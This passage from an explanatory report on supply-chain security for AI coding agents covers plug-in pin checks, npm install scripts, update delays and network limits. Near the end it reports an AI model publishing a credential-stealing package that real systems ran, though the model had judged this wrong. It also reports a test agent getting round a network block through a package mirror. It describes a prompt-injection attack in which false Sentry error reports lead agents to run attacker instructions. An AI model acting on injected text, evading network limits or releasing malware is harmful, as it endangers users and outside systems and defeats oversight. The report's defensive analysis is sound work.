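Agents can also fail to enforce a pin. Plug-in marketplaces for coding agents identify the reviewed version of a plug-in by a hash of its code in git, the standard version-control program. In May 2026, the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

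An attacker who controlled a plug-in's repository could make git deliver different code under the pinned identifier. The agent would report success and run that code with the user's permissions. Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved to a newer pin, the substituted code could also reach existing users (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026).

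The missing safeguard was one check that the hash of the code that arrived matched the requested hash. A marketplace couldn't make that check for the user, because the error happened on the user's machine. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Google had stopped supporting Gemini CLI and told users to move to another product. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot by the time AIR published in September. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its site blocks the misleading names the attack needs, but the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plug-ins hosted elsewhere.

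The flaw was serious because it undid the precautions of people who installed only reviewed plug-ins. Pinning was still worth having, because without it an attacker with the same control over the repository wouldn't have needed a flaw. AIR exaggerates when it calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, given Check Point's findings in February, and it sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected.

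### Turning off install scripts

Since July 2026, npm has run the install scripts of a project's dependencies only if the user allows them (GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026)). Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, says almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned in February that a dependency fetched directly from a git repository could run a program during installation even with scripts turned off. The July version also blocks such dependencies by default.

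Attackers can avoid install scripts by writing malicious code that runs when someone uses the package. The code in dforge-mcp ran when a user started the MCP server, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. The August worm still used an install script, a month after npm changed its default, which suggests that many machines were running older versions or had allowed scripts. Some packages need their install scripts to work, and a user who approves every script gets no protection from the new default.

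### Waiting before installing a new release

A delay blocks a new release until it has been public for a set time, which gives other people a chance to find malicious code. In the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day delay would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day delay would have blocked 40. In an earlier count, cited in *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), the engineer William Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

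A one-day delay would also have been enough to avoid the malicious releases of Nx, Agent Framework and LiteLLM described earlier, all of which were gone within about five hours. But these are all attacks that somebody discovered. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that age is a poor proxy for trust, because malware can stay dormant for longer than any waiting period. Sonatype sells a competing approach, but the point is sound. Delays also work less well if everyone waits. Automated scanners can detect malware before anyone installs it, but LiteLLM's March release was discovered because a user's computer crashed.

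Few projects chose a delay when they had to switch it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 had adopted a delay in the option's first ten months, most often seven days. GitHub made a three-day delay the default in July 2026.

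#### Urgent fixes

Delaying updates also delays security fixes, so Dependabot exempts updates that fix a published vulnerability. The exemption applies only after someone has published and reviewed an advisory. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found a median of 2 days between a fix and GitHub's review when the advisory began on GitHub, but 28 days when it came from the US National Vulnerability Database.

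In the typical 28-day case, a three-day delay ends long before the exemption would apply, so it postpones the fix by three days. During that time, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. This may take very little time with AI, so the delay could matter for a program exposed to the internet.

Many projects, though, already take much longer than three days to adopt a fix. In Maven, library developers often release a fix before they disclose the flaw, but projects that use the library usually don't install it before the disclosure because they update on their own schedule (*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026)). A project that combines automatic updates with a short delay may well get fixes sooner than one that updates by hand. For an agent, the hook that Sharma and colleagues built could recommend the newest release that is at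 least a few days old, with exceptions for known security fixes.

### Narrow credentials and network limits

The remaining measures assume that malicious code will run somewhere and limit what it can do. In a pipeline, that means separating low-trust jobs from the release job. In June 2026, GitHub began blocking changes to the shared cache from jobs that strangers can trigger. Such changes had linked low-trust jobs to releases at Cline and TanStack.

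Network limits don't stop theft through a permitted service. The August worm sent what it stole to a public GitHub repository. Most build jobs have to contact GitHub, so a rule that allows or blocks whole sites would have let the theft through. GitHub is testing a firewall for its build service, but so far it only records connections, which mainly helps people investigate a theft afterward.

No measurements for these limits are as direct as Santos-Grueiro's for delays. The evidence comes mostly from incidents. In one, a network block stopped one of OpenAI's test agents from contacting the internet directly, but the agent could still get out through the package mirror.

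### What official guidance covers

In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for agent applications, including supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). Badlani and Bansal stress that ASI04 concerns components an agent finds and loads while running, whereas earlier supply-chain guidance dealt mainly with what developers check before release. OWASP has since added a separate list for skills. In that list, according to Trent (2026) in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, OWASP names malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical risks, alongside excessive permissions and weak isolation.

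US government guidance on software supply chains is older and more general. The 2022 Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that software producers separate and protect their development environments, let customers verify a release, and record where its components came from. A 2022 developer guide from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence recommends reproducible builds and builds without network access as more advanced protections.

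That advice applies directly to an agent's vendor. It is less helpful to a user whose agent installs a new package halfway through a task, which is the gap that ASI04 addresses. OWASP's lists are voluntary, and SLSA's rules are mandatory only for a build system that claims a particular level.

### Dividing the effort

None of this guidance settles how much to spend on each measure. In the running example, the developer can't protect the vendor's publishing token or the marketplace's cache, but can make harmful updates less likely, restrict install scripts or improve the runtime controls. Suppose one unit of effort halves the chance of any one of these failures. With the invented probabilities from the previous section, the best use of each unit is:

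| Unit | Best use | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.18% |
| 1 | Harmful updates | 1.44% |
| 2 | Harmful updates | 1.07% |
| 3 | Install scripts | 0.77% |
| 4 | Harmful updates | 0.59% |
| 5 | Install scripts | 0.44% |
| 6 | Harmful updates | 0.34% |
| 7 | Install scripts | 0.27% |
| 8 | A runtime control | 0.22% |

Dividing eight units this way cuts the risk by 90%. Putting all eight into runtime controls would still leave a risk of 2.08%. The best choice keeps changing because each improvement to a route leaves less to gain there.

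Real measures don't come in equal units. By Santos-Grueiro's count, a one-day delay lets through about 12% of malicious releases, so it could do about as much as the first two units for almost no money. (It wouldn't necessarily help with the marketplace, where an attacker could alter the file of an old version.)

Defence should be split differently when the attacker picks the cheapest route. Take the earlier costs of 15 for the token route and 120 for the front route, and add a dependency route that costs 30. If each unit of defence adds one unit to one route's cost, the first 15 units bring the token route up to 30. After that, raising the attacker's lowest cost by one unit takes two units of defence, one for each of the token and dependency routes. If the keys are worth 100 to the attacker, both routes become unprofitable after a total of about 155 units.

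The developer can also reduce the loss from a successful attack. If the cloud key accounts for 60% of the possible damage, moving it out of the agent's reach cuts the expected loss by 60% on every route, including any the developer has overlooked. Making one runtime control perfect would cut the expected loss by 4%. Moving the key helps less if another stolen credential, such as the token for the company's source repositories, leads to the same cloud account.

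### What to pay for first

People in the field disagree about which protections to fund first. The case for better model-level safeguards is that many attacks involve no tampered software. The security company Tenet showed that an outsider could send false error reports to Sentry, a crash-tracking service. When a developer asked an agent to fix the errors, the agent mistook the attacker's instructions for repair advice and ran them. Tenet reports that this worked 85% of the time across popular agents (Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). An attestation or a release delay would not stop this attack, but a model that recognised the trick could refuse. The agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data, so a warning in the prompt is not enough.

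Trent argues for enforcing limits from outside the agent, treating it as untrusted code that may do anything its permissions allow. In a cybersecurity test that Trent cites, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had noted that publishing real malware would be wrong, but continued because it believed it was in a simulation. A working network limit would have stopped it regardless of what it believed. The test was supposed to have such a limit, but the isolation had failed, so someone also needs to check that enforcement is switched on.

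The best argument for starting with the supply chain is that one change there can protect many users. When npm turned off install scripts, it protected everyone who used the new version, including people who had never thought about the problem. Some basic checks are also still missing for agents. Badlani and Bansal report that researchers submitted a malicious test entry to eleven marketplaces for MCP servers, and nine accepted it without review. Reviewing entries would probably be much less work for those nine than defending themselves separately would be for all their users.

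Which measure to fund first therefore depends on who is paying. Registries and vendors control weak points that no customer can fix, so they should begin by securing publishing and delivery. For a company that runs other people's agents, limits on keys and network access look like the best first investment, since they reduce the damage from both a malicious package and a misled model. A short delay on updates costs so little that the company can do both.
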